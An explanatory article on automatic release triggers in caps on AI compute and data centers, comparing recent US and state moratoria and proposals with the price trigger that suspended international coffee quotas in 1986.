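# Automatic release triggers in caps on AI compute and deployment

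## What is an automatic release trigger?

A cap is a binding upper limit on a quantity, such as the number of bags of coffee a country may export or the amount of computation a company may use to train an AI model. Caps often include release conditions, which are stated conditions under which the cap rises, pauses or ends. An automatic release trigger, or release trigger for short, is a release condition that takes effect by rule when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without anyone having to vote or sign anything.

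Proposals to limit AI drew wide support in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. Most proposed limits are meant to end eventually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that how they should end has had little attention, because early work focused on the restrictions themselves.

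### What a cap on AI can limit

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which in practice mostly means multiplying and adding numbers that have a fractional part. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast chips work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so by the same analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed.

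*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. By December 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was estimating roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate is a round figure from a party to a political dispute, but it indicates the scale.

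There is no settled rule for which compute to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference matters a good deal for a cap, because under the narrower count a developer could shift work into uncounted stages.

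A cap on computing capacity limits the hardware rather than any single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which would cap chip production. Scher and colleagues would also ban clusters larger than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision. At that speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the hardware limit makes the forbidden training run impractically slow.

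Deployment is the stage at which people use the finished model. A single answer takes very little compute, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take far more in total than training did. A deployment cap might limit how many systems are in service or keep a particular model out of service. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft US bill that would do the latter. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a federal judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Such a cap leaves the trained model in existence, while a cap on training compute does not restrict the use of models that developers finished before it began.

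### The five parts of a trigger

Suppose the exporters of a commodity agree to sell no more than 100 units a month in total. Their agreement suspends this quota if the market price stays above $50 a unit for 45 days in a row, and restores it when the price falls back to $50. A similar clause once governed international coffee quotas.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger variable | Which quantity to watch | The daily market price |
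| Threshold | What level counts as a crossing | $50 a unit |
| Confirmation window | How long the crossing must last | 45 days in a row |
| Size of the release | How far the cap loosens | Entirely: no quota at all |
| Reinstatement rule | What brings the cap back | A price of $50 or less |

In this example, a bad harvest pushes the price above $50 on day 10. It climbs to $58, then falls to $49 on day 40. The price has been above the threshold for 30 days, fewer than the 45 required, so the quota stays in force and the count resets to zero. On day 50 the price rises above $50 again and stays there. Day 94 is the forty-fifth day in a row, so the quota lapses on day 95. Exporters sell 130 units over the next month. The price then falls to $50 on day 130, and the quota of 100 returns.

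The timing of the release in that example depended mostly on the length of the confirmation window. A 20-day window would have released the quota on day 30, during a spike that was about to pass by itself, while a 90-day window would have kept buyers waiting until day 140. Whoever drafts the clause has to weigh unnecessary releases against late ones, because no window length avoids both.

A release can happen in steps instead of all at once. A stepped release might raise the quota to 110 units and then, if the price were still above $50 after another 45 days, to 120. Finke pictures a similar AI agreement, in which the limit on training compute rises gradually, with each increase following some condition being met.

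The invented clause's reinstatement rule, its fifth part, is badly drafted. Suppose 100 units a month keep the price at $55 and 130 units lower it to $45. The quota then returns as soon as the price falls to $50, the price goes back to $55, and 45 days later the quota lapses again. This cycle repeats for as long as demand holds. A lower threshold for reinstatement, perhaps $40, would stop the cycle by keeping the quota off until demand itself weakened. If a clause has no reinstatement rule, the release is permanent unless the parties negotiate a new cap.

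Even the trigger variable needs to be chosen with some care. Somebody has to publish the price, and exporters who want the quota lifted can hold back stock for a few weeks to push the price above the threshold.

### What a release trigger is not

Most of the compute thresholds in current AI law impose duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may also argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The threshold doesn't forbid the developer to train a model ten times as large. An automatic release trigger, by contrast, removes a limit when its threshold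 is crossed.

Automatic release triggers are easy to confuse with compute thresholds, because thresholds are also called triggers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a compute threshold "a trigger for further scrutiny", and *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on their use in regulation, describes them as an initial filter. In both papers, crossing the threshold tightens oversight. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The first number is a threshold for duties and the second is a cap, but neither is a release trigger, because reaching it doesn't loosen any restriction.

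A discretionary waiver loosens a cap only if someone decides to grant it. Under the same draft treaty, an international technical body could let a project, such as a medical one, train above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the United States or China vetoed the exception. A similar case involved deployment. US export-control restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and The News International reports that they were lifted on 30 June. With a release trigger, the date or test result that restored access would have been set in advance.

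A release trigger also differs from withdrawal. A state that withdraws chooses to free itself from the agreement, usually after giving notice, and the cap still applies to the states that stay. Finke would let a state leave an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A release trigger loosens the cap under the agreement, so a state can use the extra room without leaving.

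### What a trigger can watch

Trigger variables fall into five kinds.

- Price: the cap loosens when the thing it limits becomes too expensive, for instance when a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide passes a set figure.
- Date: the cap loosens when a period runs out. An outline for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026 includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.
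- A rival's conduct: the cap loosens for one party because a competitor or an outside state has gone past the limit. A provision of this sort is a rival clause.
- Emergency: the cap loosens during a disaster or a shortage, as limits on truck drivers' hours do. An official usually has to declare the emergency, so some discretion survives and only the consequence is automatic.
- Evidence of safety: the cap loosens when a test or a research result indicates that the danger has shrunk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would not cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports.

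Pachocki's milestone would be a release trigger if anyone could read the result off a test, because the cap could then loosen by rule, but merely a release condition if experts had to judge whether the result was good enough. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their ban, among them an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, are plainly release conditions. Their draft does contain one small release trigger, which is based on a date. The head of the technical body may change the compute thresholds at once when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council acts by consensus and begins with two members, the United States and China, so an emergency tightening would lapse if either of them objected.

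### The case for automatic release, and the main worry

One argument for a release trigger is that it makes a cap acceptable to those it binds, who can't know in advance how much they will lose by signing up. Buyers in the invented example might refuse a quota that could drive the price to $200, and the $50 clause limits their potential loss. Finke makes a related argument about states, whose views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields. They will therefore prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, and are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom. However, this argument supports any kind of exit, and the treaties Finke surveys rely mainly on withdrawal clauses. None of them includes criteria for ending the whole treaty. A trigger gives a state less freedom than a right to withdraw, so it may attract fewer signatories.

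The other argument is that with a rule, the bargaining happens when the agreement is signed, before anyone knows who will gain. Once the price has been above $50 for a month, the exporters may be earning more from the quota than they ever have, and they could demand something in return for voting to suspend it. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, any lasting change needs the consent of both the American and the Chinese member of the council, so either could hold up a release to win an unrelated concession.

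A number left to a later decision may also go unchanged. The Commission must amend the EU's 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU threshold only imposes duties, so this is weak evidence about caps, but an automatic rule is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

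The main worry is that the trigger loosens the cap when the cap matters most. Suppose the 100 units are permits for large training runs, and the threshold is a permit price of $50 million. Someone discovers a technique that makes each run yield a far more capable model. Every developer wants a permit, the price rises from $20 million to $60 million, and 45 days later there is no limit on training, just when one more run carries the greatest risk. If the price had risen because a chip factory burned down, the same release might have done little harm, but the trigger depends only on the price, so it lifts the cap in both cases. In a commercial quota, the clause is meant to add supply when the price is high.

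The other trigger variables have similar problems. A rival clause releases the cap when the race is at its closest. A date releases it whether or not the danger has passed. Evidence of safety is the only variable meant to track the danger itself, but Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting the condition, regardless of its purpose.

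## How do existing and proposed caps on AI come to an end?

Very few of the caps on AI that governments have adopted or debated contain a release trigger. Most last until officials finish a study or a legislature passes another law. A few expire on a fixed date, and those dates are the only clear triggers.

Many of the newest caps are moratoria on new data centers, the buildings that house AI chips. They limit the growth of computing capacity, but existing chips keep running and developers may train any model on them. By March 2026, more than 100 local communities in the United States had adopted a moratorium and 12 states were considering their own, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

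### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national version that month. She introduced it in the House on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop the construction and upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, regardless of the site's intended use.

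The moratorium would end only once Congress has enacted laws that "ensure" a list of results and one of those laws "expressly terminates" the moratorium. Under those laws, the federal government must review and approve AI products before release. Workers must share in the gains from AI, with policies in place to prevent job losses. New data centers must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must be able to reject them.

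That last requirement rules out automatic release, because the moratorium continues until Congress expressly votes to end it. Without the requirement, if Congress passed a law on AI approvals in 2027, one on workers in 2028 and one on data centers in 2029, the moratorium would arguably end when the third law took effect, and builders would go to court to argue that it had.

A later Congress could end the moratorium with a single-sentence law, even if nothing on the list of results had been delivered, because one Congress can't stop another from repealing an ordinary statute. The list is therefore better read as the sponsors' opening terms. The difficulty of passing any law would keep the moratorium in place. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators could block a repeal by withholding their votes.

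The bill's findings quote a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a ban on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The termination clause does not include this test, and its closest condition is federal approval of products. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly figures on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs. Those figures could have served as trigger variables for the environmental part of the list, but the bill does not use them to determine when the moratorium ends.

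The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to block exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The sponsors present this as a way to stop a global race. The ban would stop applying to a country once it had such laws, with no further vote in Congress. That is closer to a release trigger than anything in the moratorium, but the bill has no procedure for judging which laws are comparable. A country with strict AI safety rules but no plan for sharing the wealth could easily fail to qualify.

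The moratorium and the export ban also would not necessarily end together. A country that passed the required laws in 2027 could import American chips for new data centers while building them in the United States was still illegal. After Congress lifted the moratorium, the export ban would continue because it has no termination clause.

### New York's order and New York's bill

New York adopted the first statewide pause on data centers on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. She had not signed a separate moratorium bill that the legislature passed in June. Accounts differ on what kind of law the pause is and how long it lasts. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* suggests a statute in its headline and gives the length as one year.

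The order has no one-year limit either. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's note from the day of the signing, points out that "up to one year" comes from the governor's press release and that the order has no deadline. Two other law firms read the order the same way in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) and Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

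Under the order, the state's environmental agency stops processing discretionary permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as are applications the agency had already accepted as complete. Local permits continue, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit may avoid the pause. The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a statewide study of how data centers affect the power grid, water, air and nearby communities.

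This is close to a release trigger in form, since the pause ends once the study is complete, without a new decision. But the state that imposed the pause also controls the study, and it can finish quickly with a thin report or take three years over a thorough one. The trigger also depends only on the study's completion, so the pause would end even if the study found severe harm. The department has some firm deadlines, including one of 12 February 2027 for a white paper on connecting large users to the grid, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but meeting or missing them has no effect on the pause.

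The effect of this uncertainty depends on how much data center capacity is waiting to connect. Requests for more than 12 gigawatts of connections were pending when the governor signed. The trade group Tech:NYC called even twelve months "far too long", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Developers can plan around a twelve-month delay, at some expense, but it is harder to finance a project whose permit depends on when an agency finishes its work.

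By contrast, the legislature's bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would impose a one-year moratorium on state environmental permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the National Law Review. The moratorium would start on the day the governor signs the bill, and projects already under construction could continue. The environmental agency would have 18 months to report on the industry's effects and recommend further rules, so the moratorium would expire six months before the report was due.

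If Hochul signed on 31 December 2026, permits could resume at the end of 2027, the report would be due in mid-2028, and utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new electricity rates for data centers fully into effect. Developers would know when permits could resume, but the state could then issue them for at least six months without the evidence that the pause was meant to provide.

Signing the bill would not cancel the order. A planned 30-megawatt facility could then seek its permit after a year, but a 60-megawatt one might have to keep waiting for the Department of Public Service unless the governor withdrew the order first. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that, as of 23 November, she had not acted on the bill and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say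 the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that it was still on its way to her desk on 2 December.

### Maine and Texas

Maine's legislature had put its dates in a more sensible order. Its bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. A 13-member council would have reported by 1 February 2027, according to the veto message from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026). Legislators would then have had nine months to act on the findings or extend the moratorium before it lapsed.

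Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026 for a reason unrelated to how it would end. She called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that this one had no exemption for a locally popular project in the town of Jay, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The fixed end date evidently didn't make the cap acceptable to a governor who wanted one particular project to go ahead. This single veto is weak evidence against the argument that a promised release wins support for a cap.

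On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott sent a letter telling the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection to the grid. No project could move forward until they had finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). In response, ERCOT held back its first batch of notices telling utilities how it had classified large power users, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported that month that nobody could say how long the audit would take.

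As in New York, the regulators who run the exercise decide when it is over. The Texas audit differs in that its results affect which projects can connect. The statewide pause ends regardless of what the auditors find, but a project that fails to meet the regulators' requirements still gets no connection. The auditors are looking for threats to the power supply, so a project could pass whatever its owner planned to train there.

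### Country limits on chips

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. It exempted 18 close allies and continued to block nearly all sales to countries under US arms embargoes.

The Commerce Department measured the allocations in "total processing performance", which for one chip is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 989 × 16, or 15,824. Each capped country had 790 million to use between 2025 and 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.

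A government could double its allocation, to roughly 100,000 chips, by signing an arrangement with the United States that aligned their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy. This release condition was unusual because it rewarded the importing country for its own conduct. Washington had to agree to each arrangement, so the condition was not an automatic trigger.

The caps ended for a reason unrelated to these terms. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal followed in 2026 (91 FR 74970), so the caps remained in the regulations for more than a year without limiting anyone. A carefully written release condition gives a country little assurance if the next administration can drop the whole cap.

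### The limit on exempted vehicles

US law also caps the deployment of one kind of AI system. Federal safety standards for cars assume a human driver, so a manufacturer generally needs an exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, the type of exemption used for such cars covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months and lasts at most two years. An automated car that meets all the standards doesn't count towards the limit, so the cap restricts unusual designs more than driverless driving.

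The limit of 2,500 has no release condition. A company with ten years of excellent safety data would face the same limit as a newcomer until Congress changed it.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2017, would have raised the limit in steps: 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. A Senate committee approved a bill with smaller steps a month later, and neither became law. Both bills used a date as the trigger variable, so the House limit would have doubled in the second year even after a year of bad crashes. Regulators would still have had to approve each exemption and could have refused one on safety grounds, which makes a dated release less reckless than it would be alone.

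### What happens if nobody acts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be harder to loosen than any of these laws, because its ban on large training runs would stay in force until the American and Chinese council members both agreed to change it.

The table sorts the caps by what ends them. Its last column shows what happens if no one acts, which is often easier to predict than the result of a vote.

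| Cap | Status | What loosens or ends it | Type | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal data center moratorium | Bill introduced in 2026 | A new law that expressly ends it | Discretionary | Cap stays |
| Export ban in the same bill | Bill introduced in 2026 | Comparable laws in the importing country | Conditional, with a judgement | Ban stays |
| New York executive order | In force since July 2026 | Completion of a state study | Automatic, but the state controls the event | Cap stays |
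| New York bill | Awaiting the governor in early December 2026 | One year from signing | Dated | Cap ends |
| Maine bill | Vetoed in April 2026 | 1 November 2027 | Dated | Cap ends |
| Texas connection pause | Ordered in August 2026 | Completion of an audit | Automatic, but regulators control the event | Cap stays |
| AI Diffusion Rule allocations | Repealed in 2026 | An arrangement with Washington | Discretionary | Cap stays |
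| 2,500 exempted vehicles | In force | A new law | Discretionary | Cap stays |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 | Never enacted | The start of each new year of the schedule | Dated, in steps | Cap rises |
| Draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban | Proposal | Agreement of the American and Chinese council members | Discretionary | Cap stays |

Only three of the ten caps have a true release trigger, and all three triggers are dates. One failed in the Senate, a governor vetoed another, and the third was still awaiting a signature. The New York order and the Texas pause would qualify only under a loose definition, because the authority that imposed the cap also brings about the event that ends it.

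Most of the data center pauses exist to give a government time to write rules. Drafters tie the end of a pause to something they can observe, such as a date or a finished report, partly because it is difficult to measure whether good rules are ready. Either may arrive before the rules do. The federal bill avoids that by tying release to the laws themselves, but its moratorium could outlast its purpose because Congress can't agree on what should replace it.

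## What happened when commodity quotas were suspended by a price trigger?

No AI cap that governments have adopted or debated has a price trigger. International coffee quotas had one, which lifted them in February 1986 after a drought in Brazil. The quotas stayed off for 19 months, although the treaty had a rule for reinstating them. They lapsed again in July 1989, this time because the members couldn't agree on new terms, and have never returned.

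### What the coffee agreement limited

The International Coffee Agreement was a treaty between coffee-growing and coffee-buying countries. Governments negotiated versions of it in 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983. By the mid-1980s, its 50 producing and 25 consuming members accounted for 99% of the world's coffee production and about 85% of its consumption, according to *The world coffee market and the international coffee agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988).

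Coffee prices swing widely because neither growers nor drinkers respond quickly to them. A new tree takes three to five years to bear a crop, and growers harvest existing trees even when prices are low. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, cites an estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by only about 2%. A modest surplus can therefore lower the price sharply, and the quotas were mainly meant to keep surplus coffee off the market.

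Each year the International Coffee Council, on which every member had a seat, set a global export quota and divided it among the exporting countries. For 1985–86 the total was 58 million 60-kilogram bags, and Brazil's share was about 30%. Each exporter received stamps to match its quota, and customs officers in importing member countries enforced the quotas by turning away any shipment without a stamped certificate of origin. Sales to countries outside the agreement did not count towards the quotas.

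The first coffee agreement did not adjust quotas automatically. When frost and fire reduced Brazil's exports in 1963, African producers asked for larger quotas to fill the gap. The International Coffee Organization, which ran the agreement, refused. Foli notes that any change needed a two-thirds majority. Two years later the members set price levels at which quotas would rise or fall, and the 1968 agreement included a similar mechanism. Disputes over quotas and the falling value of the dollar ended that system in 1972.

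No coffee quotas were in force when a severe frost hit Brazil in July 1975. The New York price of Brazilian coffee rose from 68 cents a pound that month to $3.69 in April 1977. Daily Coffee News' *A Brief History of Coffee Price Volatility in the Modern Era* (2014) traces the clause suspending quotas when prices are high to this episode. The 1976 coffee agreement began with its quotas suspended, to take effect only once the price had fallen to a stated level. The price did not fall that far until 1980.

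### How the trigger worked

The trigger variable was a "composite indicator price", the average of the prices of two groups of coffee. "Other Milds" were washed Arabica beans grown mainly in Central America, and Robusta was a cheaper bean common in Africa and Asia. On 2 July 1986 Other Milds were at 158.54 cents a pound and Robusta was at 118.07, so the indicator was 138.31 cents. The formula left out Brazilian and Colombian coffee because, according to Pieterse and Silvis, the coffee authorities in those two countries administered their own price quotations, and importers thought this would let the authorities manipulate the agreement.

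The quota rules used a 15-day moving average of the indicator. If coffee had sold at $1.38 for weeks and then jumped to $1.68, the average would rise by two cents a day and reach $1.50 on the sixth day. A single day back at $1.38 would lower the average by at most two cents, so it could not restart the count once the average was more than two cents above a threshold.

The aim was a price between $1.20 and $1.40. Outside that band the quota changed in steps, as Pieterse and Silvis set out.

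| Fifteen-day average price | Effect |
|---|---|
| Above $1.50 for 45 market days in a row | Quotas suspended |
| $1.50 | 3 million bags added |
| $1.45 | 1 million bags added |
| $1.40 | 1 million bags added |
| $1.20 | 1 million bags removed |
| $1.15 | 1 million bags removed |
| Below $1.15 | Council meets |
| About $1.345 or less after a suspension | Quotas return |

The treaty gives formulas rather than dollar figures. Under Article 33 of the *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1986), suspension required a price at least 3.5% above the highest price at which quotas were raised. If that price was $1.45, the threshold was about $1.50. Quotas returned at 3.5% above the midpoint between the highest price for raising them and the lowest price for cutting them. If those prices were $1.45 and $1.15, the midpoint was $1.30 and quotas returned at $1.3455.

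The return price was therefore about 15 cents below the suspension price, which made a cycle of repeated lapses and returns less likely.

Article 33 also had two confirmation windows. The quotas lapsed after 30 market days if every quota increase had already taken effect, but after 45 if the last increase came only when the average price reached the suspension level. The longer window applied to coffee because its last and largest increase, 3 million bags, came at $1.50. That increase had about nine weeks to bring the price down before the quotas lapsed.

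The Council could override most of this, because the suspension and return clauses both begin "unless the Council decides otherwise". An override needed two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers' votes, counted separately. A small group on either side could therefore stop the Council from overriding an automatic suspension, but could not override it alone.

The quota changed considerably in the years before the drought. It fell from 57.4 million bags to 51.4 million during 1980–81, and rose from 56.2 million to 60.2 million during 1983–84 as prices rose. The price steps don't explain all of these changes, because some came from Council decisions and from countries that couldn't fill their quotas. In every year from 1980 to 1985, total exports to member countries came within 1.5% of the final quota, which suggests that the quota did restrict exports.

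### The drought and the suspension of 1986

Brazil usually grew about 30% of the world's coffee. In late 1985 a drought damaged the crop due for harvest in 1986. By 16 December coffee futures (contracts for later delivery) had reached $2 a pound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Futures Soar Again* (1985). The Organization soon raised the quota as far as the rules allowed, but the price kept climbing.

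Anyone could work out when the quotas would end. The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Futures Prices Dip Sharply* reported that in December traders already expected them to end on 17 February. The Organization's own count was due to finish on 18 February, so it had started in mid-December.

Few exporters wanted to wait that long. Colombia's president, Belisario Betancur, wrote to 15 producing countries in December calling for an immediate end to the quotas. In January the producers as a group backed early suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Producers Support Lifting of Export Limits*. Colombia's representative pointed to 1977 and 1978, when record prices had led people to drink less coffee. But the count ran to its end, and the quotas lapsed on 19 February. The long window had kept them in place for about two months while nearly every exporter wanted them gone.

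Pieterse and Silvis write that once the quotas were suspended, exporters had to ship as much as they could to bring the price down. How much they could ship depended on stocks and transport. Brazil had harvested about 30 million bags the season before, so there was still coffee to sell in early 1986, and much of the shortage was still to come. Landlocked Uganda and Burundi, and even Colombia with its busy ports, had trouble raising their shipments quickly.

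The crop loss was also large, equal to about 17% of the world's exports in 1985. In April the Los Angeles Times (1986) put the harvest at 16 million bags, 12 million below normal. If demand was as unresponsive to price as Foli's estimate implies, and nothing else filled the gap, the price would have had to rise by roughly 90% before buyers gave up that much coffee. The three steps could add only 5 million bags between them, and removing the quota could only free up coffee that exporters already had.

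Prices were still far above $1.35 in April. By 2 July, less than five months after the suspension, the indicator was back inside the target band at $1.38. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the extra exports and how much from a correction after traders bid the price too high in December. New York futures came close to $2 again in August, when the Brazilian Coffee Institute cut its forecast for the 1986–87 crop to 11.2 million bags, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The evidence better supports the limited conclusion that the trigger removed a restriction that would have made the shortage worse, on a date everyone knew in advance.

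### Why the quotas took 19 months to return

In mid-1986, the price fell below the threshold for restoring quotas. Under the treaty, quotas should have returned no later than the following quarter unless the Council decided otherwise. They didn't, because the members couldn't agree how to divide them.

The clause for restoring quotas was weaker than the clause for suspending them, which required no agreement. If the Council had set no quotas, the Organization's executive director could announce some, but the Council then had one quarter to settle the price range and the quotas. If it failed to do either, the director's quotas lapsed. Quotas could therefore return for more than a few months only if two-thirds of the votes on each side supported the terms.

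Brazil and Colombia together held 394 of the exporters' 1,000 votes in June 1986, enough to block any such decision. The United States held 268 of the importers' 1,000 votes, so it needed only one large ally, such as France or West Germany, to block one.

The argument was about Brazil's share. Several countries had planted more coffee during the high prices of the late 1970s, and those trees were bearing by then. In September 1986 seven producers asked for larger quotas. The United States supported dividing the total differently, and Pieterse and Silvis write that the consuming countries had never tried so actively to influence the split among producers. Brazil could not fill even its existing quota after the drought, but it refused a smaller one.

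Suspension probably made this argument harder to settle. Members divided quotas partly according to past exports, so a country with spare coffee had reason to export as much as possible during a suspension and then claim a bigger share. Pieterse and Silvis list this as a general weakness of quota systems based on history.

Talks in London failed in early March 1987. By then the 15-day average coffee price had fallen to 114.66 cents, according to a Reuters story preserved on MetaCPAN, a software archive. A price that low would have triggered two quota cuts if quotas had been in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee prices again tumbled on world markets* (1987) reported that week that New York futures had dropped from more than $1.20 to $1.04 in about a day. The average price was below 90 cents by the middle of the year.

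The coffee quotas returned in October 1987, at 58 million bags, with the same target band of $1.20 to $1.40. A negotiated deal restored them at least seven months after the price had fallen far enough for the rule to require them. Importers had used the delay to fill their warehouses with cheap coffee.

The members could at least restart the system quickly once they had a deal, because they had kept most of its procedures in place. At the January 1986 talks, producers had asked to keep the stamps and certificates during the suspension, while many importing countries wanted to spare their customs services the work. The treaty put exporters in charge of the certificates while quotas were suspended and asked importers to cooperate. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987) set out how the Community's own members would handle them. The Organization therefore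 still had figures on what each country was exporting.

The automatic steps soon took effect again in January 1988, when the indicator stood at $1.1491 and the Organization cut that quarter's exports by 1 million bags without a new vote. Together with an earlier cut, this reduced the annual total to 55.5 million bags, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Producers Cut Export Quota in Bid to Stabilize Prices*.

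Another automatic quota cut looked likely in April, but futures prices fell. The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Futures Fall as Hopes for Tighter Supply Fade* explains that shipments from October to March had been the lowest in six years because some producers were holding coffee back. A lower quota makes no difference to a country already exporting less than its limit.

### The end of the quotas in 1989

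In October 1988 the members agreed on a quota of 56 million bags for 1988–89, which turned out to be their last. The indicator was at $1.14, and the members aimed to keep it between $1.15 and $1.45, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New coffee production quotas aimed at stabilizing* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Plummets on News of Discord at Price Pact Meeting* reports that a month later the United States was threatening to leave. The members failed to agree on new terms, and the quotas ended in July 1989.

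The price trigger played no part in this. It would have lifted the quotas only after nine weeks of prices above roughly $1.50, and coffee was much cheaper than that. If anything, a price that low was a reason to tighten the quota. Exporters began selling their surplus into an already well-supplied market. The New York price of Brazilian coffee fell by about a third, from $1.15 in June to 78 cents in July, and Foli puts the average for the next four years at around 70 cents.

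| | February 1986 | July 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The price trigger | Failure to agree on new terms |
| Price beforehand | About $2 | About $1.15 |
| Supply | Drought in Brazil | Surplus stocks |
| Price afterwards | Back in the target band by July | Down by a third in a month |
| Return of quotas | October 1987 | Never |

Foli blames two problems for the breakdown. The first was that exporters sold coffee cheaply outside the agreement. Sales to non-members rose from about 9% of exports in 1976–77 to 16.5% in 1984–85, and in mid-1984 non-members paid half as much as members. Some of this coffee then entered member countries. The second problem was that the Organization did not impose the treaty's penalty on exporters that exceeded their quotas, which was to deduct 110% of the excess from later quotas.

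Suspending the quotas had temporarily relieved this problem. Sellers no longer had a reason to offer outsiders a discount, and the two prices converged in 1986.

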